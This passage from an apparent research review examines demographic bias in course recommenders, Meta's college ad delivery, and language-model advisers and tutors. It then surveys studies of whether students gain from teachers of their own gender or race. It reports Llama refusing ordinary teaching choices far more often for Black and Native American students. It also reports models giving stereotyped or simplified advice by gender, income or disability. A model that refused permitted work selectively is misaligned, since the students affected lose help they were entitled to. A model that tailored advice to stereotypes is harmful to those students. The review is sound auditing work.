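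The algorithms also differ in which subjects they recommend. Several take more than half of their recommendations from the most popular category, development. The best-seller list increases that category's share by 50% compared with its share of the ratings, whereas two other algorithms reduce it by about 10%. So a learner interested in other subjects may see more or fewer technical courses depending on the algorithm.

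Popularity bias can reduce gender matching and still be bad for instructors. If an algorithm recommends only 1% of this catalogue, about 300 courses, women and men will see many of the same ones. Its excess match rate could be close to zero while nearly all instructors, including most of the women, get no exposure. And if the early best sellers in programming happened to be by men, everyone would see mostly courses by men.

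Other tests on course platforms have found inequalities among both learners and instructors. In *Equality of Learning Opportunity via Individual Fairness in Personalized Recommendations*, Marras, Boratto and Fenu (2021) found that recommenders offer learners systematically unequal learning opportunities. In *Enabling cross-continent provider fairness in educational recommender systems*, Boratto (2022) found that rankings of MOOC teachers favoured those from the continents that already had the most.

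### Race and college advertisements

The closest thing to evidence of matching on a live platform comes from advertising. Colleges that advertise on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, choose a target audience, but Meta's software selects who in that audience sees the ad, partly by predicting how relevant it will be to each person. Ad delivery is therefore a kind of recommender, even though the college pays for the recommendation.

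Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, bought ads for real American colleges and measured who saw them. Black students make up 25% of students at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones, so they paired for-profit colleges with public colleges that also offered online degrees and were not very selective. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% are. The ads in each pair had the same wording apart from the college's name, and showed a campus or a logo instead of people.

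Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an advertisement, but it does tell them the region, which the researchers used to infer race. They built an audience from North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, with 15,000 Black voters from one group of regions and 15,000 White voters from another. For example, if all the Black voters on the list lived around Raleigh and all the White voters around Charlotte, a view in Raleigh would have to come from a Black voter. The researchers then repeated the test with the regions swapped, in case the places themselves affected the result. Both advertisements in a pair ran for the same 24 hours, with the same budget and audience.

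Their measure of skew is

D = (Black share of the for-profit advertisement's viewers) − (Black share of the public college advertisement's viewers)

Imana and colleagues compare the two shares with each other, not with 50%. If more Black than White members of the audience were online that day, or if other advertisers were bidding heavily for White users, both shares would rise together and D would stay the same. The baseline cancels out of D for the same reason it cancels out of w − m.

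D was positive in all six tests (three pairs of colleges, each with two arrangements of regions) and statistically significant in five. The exception was one of the two tests of the pair whose student bodies differed least. In one test of Strayer against Colorado State, D was 0.07. Each advertisement reached at least 1,500 people, and with that many viewers a difference of about 0.03 is already unlikely to be chance.

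The researchers then ran advertisements that the colleges had used. For-profit colleges' advertisements more often showed Black faces and public colleges' more often showed White ones, so the researchers paired a for-profit advertisement showing a Black face with a public one showing a White face. The skew grew in all three pairs, reaching 0.11 for Strayer and Colorado State, and was significant in each. Further tests used three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over marketing or recruitment. Each university's advertisement had a larger share of Black viewers than the public college's, and the difference was significant for two of them. Black people made up 52% of viewers for DeVry University's advertisement and 44% for Colorado State's.

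Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta's algorithm discriminates by race. Their experiment measures who saw the advertisements, not why the software chose those users, so it can't rule out that Black users may have been more likely to click on the for-profit advertisement. The researchers had asked Meta to maximise visits to the colleges' websites, and the colleges in a pair also differ in reputation and name recognition. But if the software sends Black users to for-profit colleges because Black users responded to such colleges before, that is still learned matching, as when a course recommender sends women to women instructors.

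The consequences are arguably worse here than with instructors. Imana and colleagues cite studies in which students at for-profit colleges had lower earnings and defaulted on more loans than comparable students elsewhere. After earlier audits and a legal settlement, Meta had already begun to limit this kind of skew in advertisements for housing, jobs and credit, but not for education.

This audit examined matches between a person's race and the racial make-up of a college's students. It did not examine matches with instructors, and people scrolling through Facebook may respond differently from people searching for a course.

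### Language models as study advisers

Auditors can test a language model more easily by sending the same request many times, changing only the student's gender or race, and comparing the answers.

Shailya and colleagues, whose models tended to suggest engineering to men and social sciences to women, built their 360 students by combining three genders, three levels of wealth and 40 nationalities. They put each request to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B ten times and analysed more than 25,000 recommendations. One of their scores measures how well the suggested programmes fit the student's academic interests. It sorts interests and programmes into five broad subject areas and computes

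(areas in both sets) / (areas in either set)

If a student is interested in engineering and the model suggests one programme in engineering and one in social science, the score is 1/2. The averages were:

| Model | Men | Women | Transgender students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Men got the best-fitting suggestions from every model. Even when the request included a strong engineering background, women and transgender students still received many suggestions in social policy. This is more worrying than a stereotyped answer to a request that gives only demographic details, because students can't fix it by describing themselves better. The five subject areas are crude, though, and another language model assigned most of the labels.

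The gap between women and men is less consistent when gender is the only personal detail in the request. In that case, Mistral most often suggested computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to both women and men. Llama most often suggested computer science to men and data science to women, while Gemma most often suggested some form of business administration to both. For transgender students, Gemma and Llama most often suggested gender studies, and Mistral most often suggested social work. Comparing only the most frequent suggestions can hide differences among the rest, but on this evidence, the models matched subjects to identity most clearly for transgender students.

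Mistral's suggestions for poorer students also scored about 41% lower on university reputation than its suggestions for rich students, although the request included no information about the student's grades.

*From Interests to Insights* describes an audit of the University of Michigan's course adviser. GPT-3.5 Turbo turns a student's request into a description of an ideal course, and the software finds the 50 real courses with the most similar descriptions. GPT-4o then picks ten of them. The developers requested courses for someone interested in machine learning, changing one word to vary the person's sex, race or sexuality separately. They ran each version 100 times.

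The introductory machine learning course appeared in every list the adviser produced, but the frequency of other courses varied widely with gender or race. A mathematical course appeared in about 90% of the women's lists and almost none of the men's, while a conceptual course appeared in about 85% of the men's lists and 10% of the women's. This is roughly the opposite of the gender stereotype. However, a technical course on computer vision appeared in about 80% of the lists for "white" and none for "black", which fits a racial stereotype.

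The developers argue that the differences probably don't come from social bias. They say a few courses fit the request so well that they always appear, while others are borderline, so any small change of wording can add or remove them. This is plausible, and the pattern for sex supports it. But they did not run the obvious control of changing a word that should not matter, such as "tall" to "short". If that also changed how often courses appeared by 80 percentage points, it would support their explanation. Repeating one sentence 100 times shows only how consistently the system responds to that sentence, so differently worded requests would be more informative.

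Even if the developers are right about the cause, the adviser's recommendations below the shared top three courses fail a test of counterfactual fairness. A Black student who never sees the computer vision course is equally disadvantaged whether or not the omission was accidental.

*Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found no significant bias in a related task. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4 to name 50 important papers, and separately 50 important scholars, in each of four areas of artificial intelligence. The scholars named did not differ significantly in gender, race or country from those on a list of important scholars that the researchers had compiled from citation counts and expert judgement. If anything, the models named slightly more scholars from developing countries.

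This result is reassuring only relative to the compiled list, which is itself mostly male, so a model that reproduces it passes the test and still shows a student mostly men. The small samples also make real differences easy to miss. If one list of 50 has 8 women and another has 15, the difference is not significant at the 5% level. The researchers inferred race from names, using different methods that often disagreed. And since the request said nothing about who was asking, the test could not have detected whether the model matched its suggestions to the student's demographics.

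All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Shailya and colleagues tested three small ones, with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and caution that larger or closed models may have different biases. The three studies disagree, which is a reason to test each new model instead of assuming that it has, or lacks, the biases found in older ones.

### Measuring matching directly

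None of these audits measures whether a live course platform pairs learners with instructors of their own gender or race. The YouTube audit left out the learner's gender, the advertising audit had no instructors, and the tests of course recommenders used old ratings.

The missing audit would collect the lists that women and men receive for the same search, label the instructors by gender, and compute w − m, the difference between women's and men's lists in the share of courses taught by women. It would not need a very large sample. If women teach 30% of the courses on men's lists and 35% of those on women's, about 140 lists of ten courses from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, assuming the places on the lists were independent. Because popular courses appear on many lists, the places aren't independent, and a real audit would need more lists.

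Getting realistic recommendation lists is harder. An auditor can open two new accounts and set one to "woman" and the other to "man", but a system that infers gender from behaviour would have no data to use. If the auditor adds viewing histories, they have to decide what women and men typically watch, and any difference in the recommendations may come from the auditor's stereotypes. Volunteers with real accounts avoid this problem, but a woman and a man who type the same words may still want different courses, so the auditor would have to compare people with similar levels and goals.

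Platforms could calculate the figure much more easily from their own logs. One that already records learners' stated gender, as Coursera said in 2019 that it did, would only have to label its instructors by gender.

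## Where else has bias been found in educational technology?

Bias found in other educational software could also turn up in recommenders, because the two have a lot in common. Recommenders train on ratings, replies and completions, which partly record how people treat one another. Some rank courses by the chance that a learner will finish, which dropout predictors also estimate. Newer ones run on the same language models used to comment on essays and explain physics.

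Ryan Baker and Aaron Hawn's review *Algorithmic Bias in Education* (2022) is a common reference for the older research, much of it on software that predicts which students will fail. Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues drew on it in *EduFair-Bench* (2026) to choose which student groups to test with AI tutors.

### Forum replies and star ratings

Baker, Dee and colleagues (2018), in *Bias in Online Classes*, tested whether people in MOOCs respond differently to a comment depending on the name it is posted under. (Rachel Baker, the first author, is not the Baker of the 2022 review.) The researchers joined the forums of 124 courses that began between August and December 2014, on subjects from accounting to epidemiology. In each course they posted eight comments under eight invented names, a woman's and a man's from each of four groups (White, Black, Indian and Chinese). They drew the comments at random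 from a list of 32 that would suit any course, such as a question about a due date, and recorded the replies over the next two weeks.

Instructors replied to 7% of the 992 comments in a study by Baker and colleagues. After adjusting for the course, the comment and its timing, the researchers found that a White man's name raised the chance of a reply by 5.8 percentage points, a 94% increase over the 6.2% reply rate for the other names.

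The statistical evidence depends on how one groups the names. The eight reply rates did not differ significantly when tested together (p = 0.285), but the rate for White men differed significantly from that of the other seven groups combined (p = 0.008). White men's names received only about 15 instructor replies, and would have received about eight at the other groups' combined rate. So the bias is plausible, but the 94% figure could easily be far too high or too low.

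Other students replied to 70% of the comments and showed no general preference for any group. However, a comment under a White woman's name was over ten percentage points more likely to get a reply from a White woman. Baker and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, and they had to guess many repliers' race and gender from photographs or names. If the result is right, a recommender trained on such replies to suggest discussion threads would learn to show White women's posts to White women.

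Star ratings affect recommendations more directly, because platforms such as Udemy use reviews to rank courses. *What Have We Learned About the Instructor's Gender Effect on Student Evaluation* (*Review of Educational Research*, 2025) reviews experiments and near-experiments on student evaluations of teaching, which it calls "arguably gender-biased." Ordinary comparisons of ratings are hard to interpret because women and men may teach different courses or teach them differently.

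An experiment summarised in Harvard Kennedy School's *What’s in a Name* separated the effect of an instructor's perceived gender from that of their real gender by swapping names. Students knew their assistant instructors only through an online discussion board. Each assistant led one group under their own name and another under the name of an assistant of the opposite gender. Assistants with a female name got significantly lower ratings, whatever their real gender. Ratings might differ for recorded lectures, where learners can see and hear the instructor.

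Even a small rating penalty can lower instructors in a ranking. Suppose women teach 30 of 100 equally good programming courses, and average ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 stars. If raters take 0.05 stars off courses taught by women, the difference will be hard to notice on a course page. But if the platform sorts by rating, women will teach about two of the top ten courses instead of three. Their courses then get fewer reviews, which can push them down further.

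Every learner would see the same ranking, so this would not be matching. But if only men applied the penalty, matrix factorisation would fit the data better by predicting lower ratings from men than from women for courses taught by women. It would then learn to match learners with instructors by gender because of men's prejudice, even though the women had no preference.

### Predicting who will finish

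A dropout predictor estimates each learner's chance of passing from their activity on a platform. A college might use a low estimate as a reason to offer help, whereas a recommender that maximises completions would suggest something else, perhaps an easier course.

Such a model can make larger errors for one group because the same behaviour can predict different outcomes in different groups. In a hypothetical course, some learners have good internet connections and others download the lectures to study offline. Among learners who log in twice a week, 20% of the well-connected ones pass and 50% of the offline ones do. If there are equal numbers of each, a model that counts only logins will give them all a 35% chance of passing. That is right on average, but 15 percentage points too high for the well-connected learners and 15 too low for the offline ones.

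This may be part of what Cock, Lallé and colleagues found in a French MOOC on project management (*Bias in MOOC Completion Prediction*). They had data from spring 2022 on 912 learners, 460 in 23 African countries and 452 in Western Europe or North America. They trained three standard models on weekly counts of each learner's actions, leaving out where the learners lived. One of their measures, the AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen learner who passed than to a randomly chosen learner who failed. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

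| Model | African learners | Western European and North American learners |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Cock and colleagues found significant bias against African learners in logistic regression and gradient boosting models. Africans were slightly over half of the learners, so a shortage of African data can't explain the bias.

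They also compared the predicted chances of passing and counted any difference between groups as unfair. That standard is close to demographic parity and more debatable, because a difference in predictions can be accurate. About 29% of the African learners passed, a much lower rate than among the others. But pass rates don't explain the pattern within Africa. Learners from Middle Africa, which includes Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, passed more often than those from Northern or Western Africa, yet logistic regression was significantly more biased against them.

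Cock and colleagues suggest that click counts suit Western conditions better. They cite educators' reports of unreliable connections in Burkina Faso and a need for offline access in Senegal. The results for individual countries are uncertain because even the largest group, from Ivory Coast, had only 82 learners.

People disagree about whether a predictor should use gender, race or nationality as an input. The argument for including them is that a model can't correct for differences it has no information about. In the example above, a model that knew which country each learner lived in could partly allow for the offline learners' low login counts. The African results give this argument some support, because leaving out the country did not prevent the bias.

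The argument against such a model is that it fails counterfactual fairness, because a diligent learner from a country with a low pass rate would be marked down for her nationality. Where possible, it would also be better to record relevant behavior directly, such as who downloaded the lectures, than to infer it from nationality.

That works only when the platform can measure the relevant behaviour, which it often can't. Keeping demographic attributes to test for bias is easier to defend than using them as inputs. Cock and colleagues could detect the bias only because the data included each learner's country. The quality of the records matters too. The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) reports that Idowu and colleagues traced bias in software that monitors students' progress mainly to the institutions' data, particularly for disability, age and gender.

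### Language models that know who the student is

A language model can adapt its teaching to a description of the student even when it has no evidence of what the student knows. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested nine models for this, with most of the work on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. They told the model that it was teaching a subject to, for example, a "low-income" or "female" student, and asked it to choose the most suitable of three to five explanations of varying difficulty. This is a small recommendation task, since the model picks an item for a learner from a list.

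Given news articles written at three levels, GPT-4o chose simpler versions for female students than for male ones. It chose harder versions for physically disabled students than for able-bodied ones, but when it wrote explanations itself, it wrote simpler ones for disabled students. Llama refused to choose a version more than 90% of the time for students described as "black" or "native american", and less than 20% of the time for anyone else.

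Weissburg and colleagues report the most bias by income and disability and the least by gender and race. However, their scores are a poor measure of how large the bias is, because the researchers divide each difference by the spread within its category. If a category had only two groups, a gap of a tenth of a school grade would get the same score as a gap of three grades.

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, explain mathematics and science problems to invented Indian and American students. They estimated the school grade level of each explanation using formulas based on features such as word and sentence length. GPT-4o-mini wrote at grade 11.23 for high-income American students and 10.62 for low-income ones, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations (SD). Across all the models and tasks, the significant income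 effects ranged from 0.21 to 0.81 SD. Differences by race, caste and gender were mostly not significant.

A simpler explanation isn't necessarily worse, and a student who struggles with English may prefer it. But the models weren't told who was struggling. They inferred it from income, disability or the language of the student's earlier schooling.

Zhao and colleagues looked at what a tutor does over a whole conversation. They gave five models, including GPT-5-mini, a line such as "This is a Grade 9 female student taking a math class." Another model played the student and never saw that line, so any consistent difference had to start with the tutor. A third model judged each of the tutor's turns, for instance on whether it broke the problem into steps or gave away the answer. For each pair of groups, the researchers ranked the questions by how much the tutor's score differed and calculated

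r = (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻)

Here W⁺ is the sum of the ranks where one group got the better tutoring, and W⁻ is the sum where the other group did. A value of 0 means neither group got better tutoring overall, and 1 or −1 means the same group always did.

The largest gaps were in physics, between students described as native and non-native speakers of English. The average size of r was 0.28 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.21 for GPT-5-mini. Gaps by gender and income were smaller. Zhao and colleagues averaged the sizes of the gaps and ignored their direction, so these figures don't show which group got better tutoring. Chance alone would produce an average of about 0.07 over the 150 physics questions GPT-5-mini answered. The language gap is well above that, but gaps near 0.10, which the researchers treat as large enough to matter, may be mostly noise.

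Two studies of essay feedback disagree about gender bias. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) asked six models to comment on 600 essays, attributing each essay once to John at an all-boys school and once to Emily at an all-girls school. They turned the comments into vectors and measured the distance between the two versions. The effect was 0.20 SD for GPT-5 mini, 0.62 for GPT-4o mini and 1.19 for Llama-3-8B, but about zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models. Changing the type of school along with the name may have increased the differences. They also found that comments for boys more often left the choice to the writer, while those for girls were more controlling.

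*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) found that language models gave different feedback on the same essays depending on how the student was described. The researchers asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two Llama models for feedback on 600 eighth-grade essays, adding a single sentence about the student to the requests. "Consider" and "may" were more typical of comments for girls, while "try" was more typical of comments for boys. The models also used "love" more often with girls and criticized them less. Comments for Hispanic students focused on correct English, while those for White students focused on evidence and argument.

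To measure such shifts, Tan and colleagues listed the 20 words most typical of the comments for each group and calculated their share of all the words, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic. Describing the student as Black raised the share of words typical for Black students from 1.0% to 2.9%. Describing the student as female raised the share of words typical for girls by less, from 6.1% to 6.7%. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers took the lists from the same comments they then measured, so the lists are more informative than the percentages.

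In practice, a language model may receive only a student's name. Tan and colleagues found that names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the smaller Llama model showed little bias when given explicit descriptions of students, but r reached 0.21 in physics when the students' names differed in both gender and ethnicity. Teachers may not know what else a model receives. Phalen told Education Week (2026) that it is unclear what student information AI tools can access once a school connects them to its other systems.

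Evidence of bias in marking is also mixed. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different scores depending on the student's stated race, social class and school. But *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring* found that small amounts of dialect in students' mathematics answers did not affect GPT's scores.

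### Students whom researchers rarely test

Most of this research concerns students in North America and Europe. Cock and colleagues found no earlier fairness research on learners from Middle Africa, and Gupta and colleagues similarly complain that research has neglected caste and the language of schooling in India. Three of the four models they tested wrote significantly simpler explanations for students from Hindi or regional-language schools than for those from English-language schools, by 0.14 to 0.26 SD, even though every request was in English.

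The categories are often crude as well. Zhao and colleagues tested only "female" and "male" students, and acknowledge that "immigrant" covers both refugees and people who moved for work. Researchers tend to vary one attribute at a time, which can hide the largest differences. When Gupta and colleagues combined several attributes, the gap between the most and least privileged students reached 2.55 school grades. That was about four times the gap that income alone produced in GPT-4o-mini's explanations for American students.

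## Do students do better with a teacher of their own gender or race?

The main educational argument for matching is that students learn more, or stay in a subject longer, when they share the teacher's gender or race. Researchers have mostly found that gender matching has tiny effects on test scores and somewhat larger effects on which subjects students enjoy and choose to study next. There are fewer strong studies of race matching, but the best-known experiment found much larger effects.

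### What counts as a matching effect

Suppose girls score higher in maths when a woman teaches them. It may be that women teach girls particularly well, or it may be that these women are better teachers, in which case boys would gain too. Researchers separate the two possibilities with a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ (girl) + β₂ (woman teacher) + β₃ (girl × woman teacher) + u

Each bracket equals 1 if the description is true and 0 if it isn't, so the last one equals 1 only for a girl with a woman teacher. The u stands for everything else that affects the score. Take these invented averages:

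| | Man teaches | Woman teaches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 50 | 53 | 3 |
| Girls | 52 | 56 | 4 |

Here β₁ is 2, the girls' lead when a man teaches. β₂ is 3, the boys' gain from having a woman teach them. β₃ is 4 − 3 = 1, the extra gain for girls. Only β₃, the interaction term, measures the same-gender teacher effect. A study of girls alone would report an effect of 4, although three quarters of it is unrelated to sharing a gender.

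A positive β₃ doesn't show who benefits. It would also be 1 if girls did equally well with male and female teachers and boys did one point worse with female teachers.

It also doesn't prove that matching is the best policy. Suppose a school has one boy, one girl and two teachers, a man and a woman, who can each take one pupil. Matching by gender gives a total score of 56 (girl) + 50 (boy) = 106, and the opposite arrangement gives 52 (girl) + 53 (boy) = 105. Matching is better by one point in total (β₃), or half a point per pupil. But a recorded course can take any number of learners, and if both pupils take the woman's course, the total is 56 + 53 = 109. On these figures, a platform that matched boys with men would lower each boy's score by three points.

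### Schools in 90 countries

The largest body of evidence comes from *Same-Sex Teacher Effects* (de Gendre, Feld and colleagues, 2024). The paper first combines 538 estimates of β₃ from 24 earlier studies of primary and secondary schools, and finds an average effect of 0.030 SD on grades and test scores. Most of the earlier studies were too small to detect an effect of that size reliably; only 79 of the 538 estimates were precise enough.

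The less precise estimates also tended to be larger, a typical sign of publication bias, which arises when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. De Gendre and colleagues corrected for this bias in 12 ways and got averages from −0.039 to 0.038 SD, so even the sign depends on the method. The negative averages all came from versions of one technique, which they describe as noisy. A small positive effect therefore seems more likely than a negative one, but the earlier studies are not enough to be sure.

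The researchers then made their own estimates from two international testing programmes, one in maths and science and the other in reading. The data cover about 3 million pupils in 90 countries between 1995 and 2019. Their preferred analysis uses 568,346 pupils who mostly had a woman for maths and a man for science, or the reverse. It tests whether girls do relatively better in the subject a woman teaches them, and boys in the subject a man does. Comparing each pupil's results across the two subjects cancels out general ability and family background. The markers didn't know the teacher's gender, so they couldn't favour matched pupils.

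The effect on test scores was 0.015 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to between the 50th and 51st. In research that de Gendre and colleagues cite, having a teacher with at least 12 years' experience instead of a beginner had about eight times the effect.

Effects on attitudes were larger, at 0.089 SD for enjoying the subject, 0.064 SD for wanting a job that uses it and 0.050 SD for confidence. Even the effect on enjoyment would move a pupil only from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

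The averages hide a difference between younger and older pupils. De Gendre and colleagues estimated the effect in each country, allowed for sampling error, and calculated the share of countries in which the true effect is positive:

| Outcome | Primary: average effect (SD) | Primary: countries with a positive effect | Secondary: average effect (SD) | Secondary: countries with a positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
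| Test scores | 0.001 | 46% | 0.013 | Nearly all |
| Enjoyment | 0.059 | 96% | 0.041 | Over 95% |
| Confidence | 0.026 | 69% | 0.027 | Over 95% |
| Wanting a related job | Not asked | Not asked | 0.058 | 97% |

In primary schools, having a teacher of the same gender does not generally raise test scores. Several countries have tried to recruit more men as primary teachers, partly to help boys catch up, but these results give little reason to expect that to work. In secondary schools, the benefit to scores is consistent but too small to matter much.

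### University courses

Adults choosing courses on a platform are more like university students than like schoolchildren. But university students often choose their instructors, so women who pick a woman may differ from women who pick a man. This problem doesn't arise at the US Air Force Academy, where the registrar randomly assigns students to sections of compulsory courses. Nearly all of each grade in these courses comes from work common to every section.

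In *Sex and Science*, Carrell, Page and West (2009) used the records of 9,481 students at the US Air Force Academy. In introductory maths and science, having a woman professor raised women's grades relative to men's by 0.10 SD (β₃). About half of that came from women doing better with a woman professor, and the other half from men doing worse. In English and history, a professor's gender made no difference to women's grades relative to men's.

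Carrell and colleagues found no significant effect on later course choices or degrees for students as a whole, but they did find one among women in the top quarter for maths on entry. Those taught introductory maths and science only by women were 26 percentage points more likely to graduate in a STEM subject than those taught only by men, which is nearly the whole gap between women and men of similar ability. However, women made up about 17% of students, so this group probably contains fewer than 400 people. Women also taught only 23% of the sections, so few students can have had only women professors. These small numbers make the size of the effect less believable than its direction.

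Elsewhere, the effects on grades are smaller. Hoffmann and Oreopoulos (2007), in *A Professor Like Me*, found that an instructor of the student's own gender raised college grades by at most 0.05 SD and made students 1.2 percentage points less likely to drop the course. The effects were smaller in maths and science, the reverse of the Air Force pattern. Having a same-gender instructor had no significant effect on which courses students chose later.

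*Supporting Females in STEM* (Fu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied 380,147 first-year students at ten public universities in Texas. It compared women with men in the same class, and each student's results across courses. The effect of gender matching on STEM grades was 0.036 SD, and women with a woman instructor were 0.6 percentage points less likely to withdraw. Women taught by women in their first semester also took slightly more STEM courses in the next, about one extra course for every 20 students. But there was no detectable effect on completing a STEM degree. The estimate was −0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8, so an average benefit of even one point looks unlikely. Students weren't randomly assigned to instructors, though the researchers argue that first-year students have little choice of instructor.

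*First Impressions Matter* (Eckrote-Nordland, Giddings and colleagues, 2026) found a more hopeful result in a single economics department. It studied 3,018 students at the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse, which placed first-year students in introductory economics classes before they could choose. Women were about 15 percentage points less likely than men to take an advanced economics course if their first instructor was a man, and about 8 points less likely if the instructor was a woman. In a typical year, with 109 women in the introductory courses, that difference means about seven more women taking an advanced course. Men's choices didn't change detectably, so the women instructors weren't simply making economics more attractive to everyone.

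Most students took a second introductory course, but having a woman teach it had no detectable additional effect. If this holds elsewhere, matching women with women throughout their studies would achieve little more than giving them a woman for the first course. However, the study had only 14 instructors of each gender, and the first instructor's effect is only borderline significant under a stricter statistical test that accounts for this small number.

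The difference between the Texas and Wisconsin results has no obvious explanation. Economics may differ from most STEM subjects, or the effect may depend on a department's particular instructors. The Texas study is far larger and covers ten universities, so it is the better guide to what to expect on an average platform.

### A trial with human tutors

Tutoring is closer to what a recommender does, because tutoring services choose or rank tutors for individual learners. *The Impact of Tutor Gender Match on Girls’ STEM Interest, Engagement* (Bleiberg, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial of gender matching in tutoring. During the 2021–22 school year, 422 ninth-graders at five schools in New England received algebra tutoring, alone or in groups of up to three. The researchers randomly assigned the groups to female or male tutors.

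Girls with female tutors reported 0.73 SD more interest in STEM than girls with male tutors. They were also 3.9 percentage points more likely to pass the year's maths course with at least a C−. Tutor gender had no significant effect on the tutoring company's final maths test.

The effect on interest is more than ten times the 0.064 SD that de Gendre and colleagues found for wanting a related job. A tutor who meets two pupils several times a week may well have more influence than a teacher with a class of 30. But only 204 students, roughly 100 of them girls, answered the questions about interest. With groups that small, chance could easily move the result by 0.4 SD in either direction. The scale combined three questions whose answers didn't agree closely, although each question alone showed a similar effect. With only nine female tutors, a few inspiring people could account for much of the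 difference.

The result on passing is weaker. Only 84 girls had female tutors, so a difference of 3.9 percentage points is about three girls. A simple comparison of groups this size has a standard error of about seven points. Bleiberg and colleagues report a standard error of 0.9 points, but they calculated it by treating the five schools as the independent units, which is unreliable with so few schools. The difference was significant only after they adjusted for students' backgrounds and earlier results.

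A further problem is that there is no sign in the trial's results that matching helped anyone pass. The researchers designed the trial to compare girls with girls and didn't estimate the interaction term, β₃, but it can be calculated from their table of results. Boys were about 6.3 points more likely to pass with a female tutor than with a male one, compared with 3.9 points for girls, so β₃ for passing is 3.9 − 6.3 = −2.4 points. None of these figures is precise, but if anything, female tutors got better results with both boys and girls. For interest in STEM, boys responded about equally to women and men, so β₃ is about 0.76 SD and the matching effect remains.

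Effects were stronger in the two schools with in-person tutoring (0.62 SD on interest) than in the three with online tutoring (0.31 SD, not significant). This would matter for online platforms, but the format varied by school and wasn't randomised, so other differences between the schools could explain it. The overall estimate of 0.73 SD is higher than both figures, when one would expect it to fall between them, so it evidently depends on how the researchers adjust the data.

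The trial is reasonable evidence that female tutors can raise girls' interest in STEM, and a good reason to run a larger trial. It doesn't show how large the effect is or whether female tutors improve girls' learning. Bleiberg and colleagues themselves reject simple matching as a policy and would prefer tutoring companies to recruit more diverse staff. Fu and colleagues found smaller effects, but suggest that colleges could give women priority for places in classes taught by women.

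### Race

The strongest evidence on race comes from Project STAR, an experiment on class size in Tennessee in the 1980s. Its organisers randomly assigned young children and their teachers to classes within each school, so whether a child had a teacher of their own race was random. *Teachers, Race, and Student Achievement in a Randomized Experiment* (Thomas Dee, 2004) analysed the results and found that a year with a teacher of the same race raised maths and reading scores by roughly three to four percentile points for both Black and White children.

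Both groups gained, so better teaching by one group of teachers can't explain the result. The figure to compare with β₃ is the sum of the two gains, which is six to eight percentile points, or between 0.15 and 0.20 SD for children near the middle of the distribution. This is at least ten times the gender effect in the 90-country data.

Gershenson, Hart and colleagues followed the same children into adulthood in *The Long-Run Impacts of Same-Race Teachers* (2022). Black children who had at least one Black teacher by third grade were 9 percentage points more likely to finish high school than Black schoolmates who had none, and 6 points more likely to enrol in college. Black teachers had no significant long-run effect on White children, so this too looks like a matching effect, but only for Black children.

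These results are impressive, but they concern young children in one American state about 40 years ago. *Investigating the impact of student-teacher ethnic congruence on school attainment outcomes* (Gorard, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 92 reports from around the world and found few studies designed well enough to establish cause and effect. Some studies found higher attainment among minority students with teachers of their own ethnicity, but many didn't. The evidence was more consistent for better relationships with staff, higher attendance and fewer disciplinary referrals.

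American researchers are often more confident. *Professional Staff Diversity and Student Outcomes* (2026) describes the benefit to minority students as a consistent finding. Researchers may disagree partly because most of the research is American and race has a different history elsewhere. Gorard and colleagues also conclude that a more diverse teaching staff has benefits whether or not schools match individual students to teachers.

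Some of the benefit may come from things that tend to go with race, such as language. *Both/And* (2025) considers shared language alongside shared race. A teacher who can explain fractions in Spanish may help a Spanish-speaking child whatever the teacher's ethnicity. If so, a platform could match on language instead of race.

Test scores may also miss part of the effect. Cleveland and Scherer (2025), in *The Effects of Teacher-Student Demographic Matching on Social-Emotional Learning*, followed the same students as their teachers changed from year to year. According to Bleiberg and colleagues, an earlier version of the study found that teachers who shared both a student's race and gender could improve attendance and interpersonal self-management (roughly, the ability to get along with others). This finding doesn't show what sharing only race or only gender would do.

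### Why a shared gender or race might help

Researchers usually propose three reasons why students might do better with a teacher of their own gender or race. Students may see the teacher as a role model and feel that people like them belong in the subject. Teachers may expect more of students from their own group, and students may respond by working harder. A teacher from the student's group may also reduce stereotype threat, the idea that worrying about confirming a stereotype, such as that women are bad at maths, makes people perform worse.

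For gender, the role-model explanation has the best support. Having a teacher of the same gender affects students' interest and job preferences more than their test scores, as one would expect if teachers change how students see a subject more than how well they learn it. De Gendre and colleagues also found that the effect on job preferences was about twice as large in countries where boys were furthest ahead in maths (0.082 SD, against 0.041), perhaps because a woman who teaches maths is more informative to girls there. In Wisconsin, better grades explained at most about a third of women's greater persistence.

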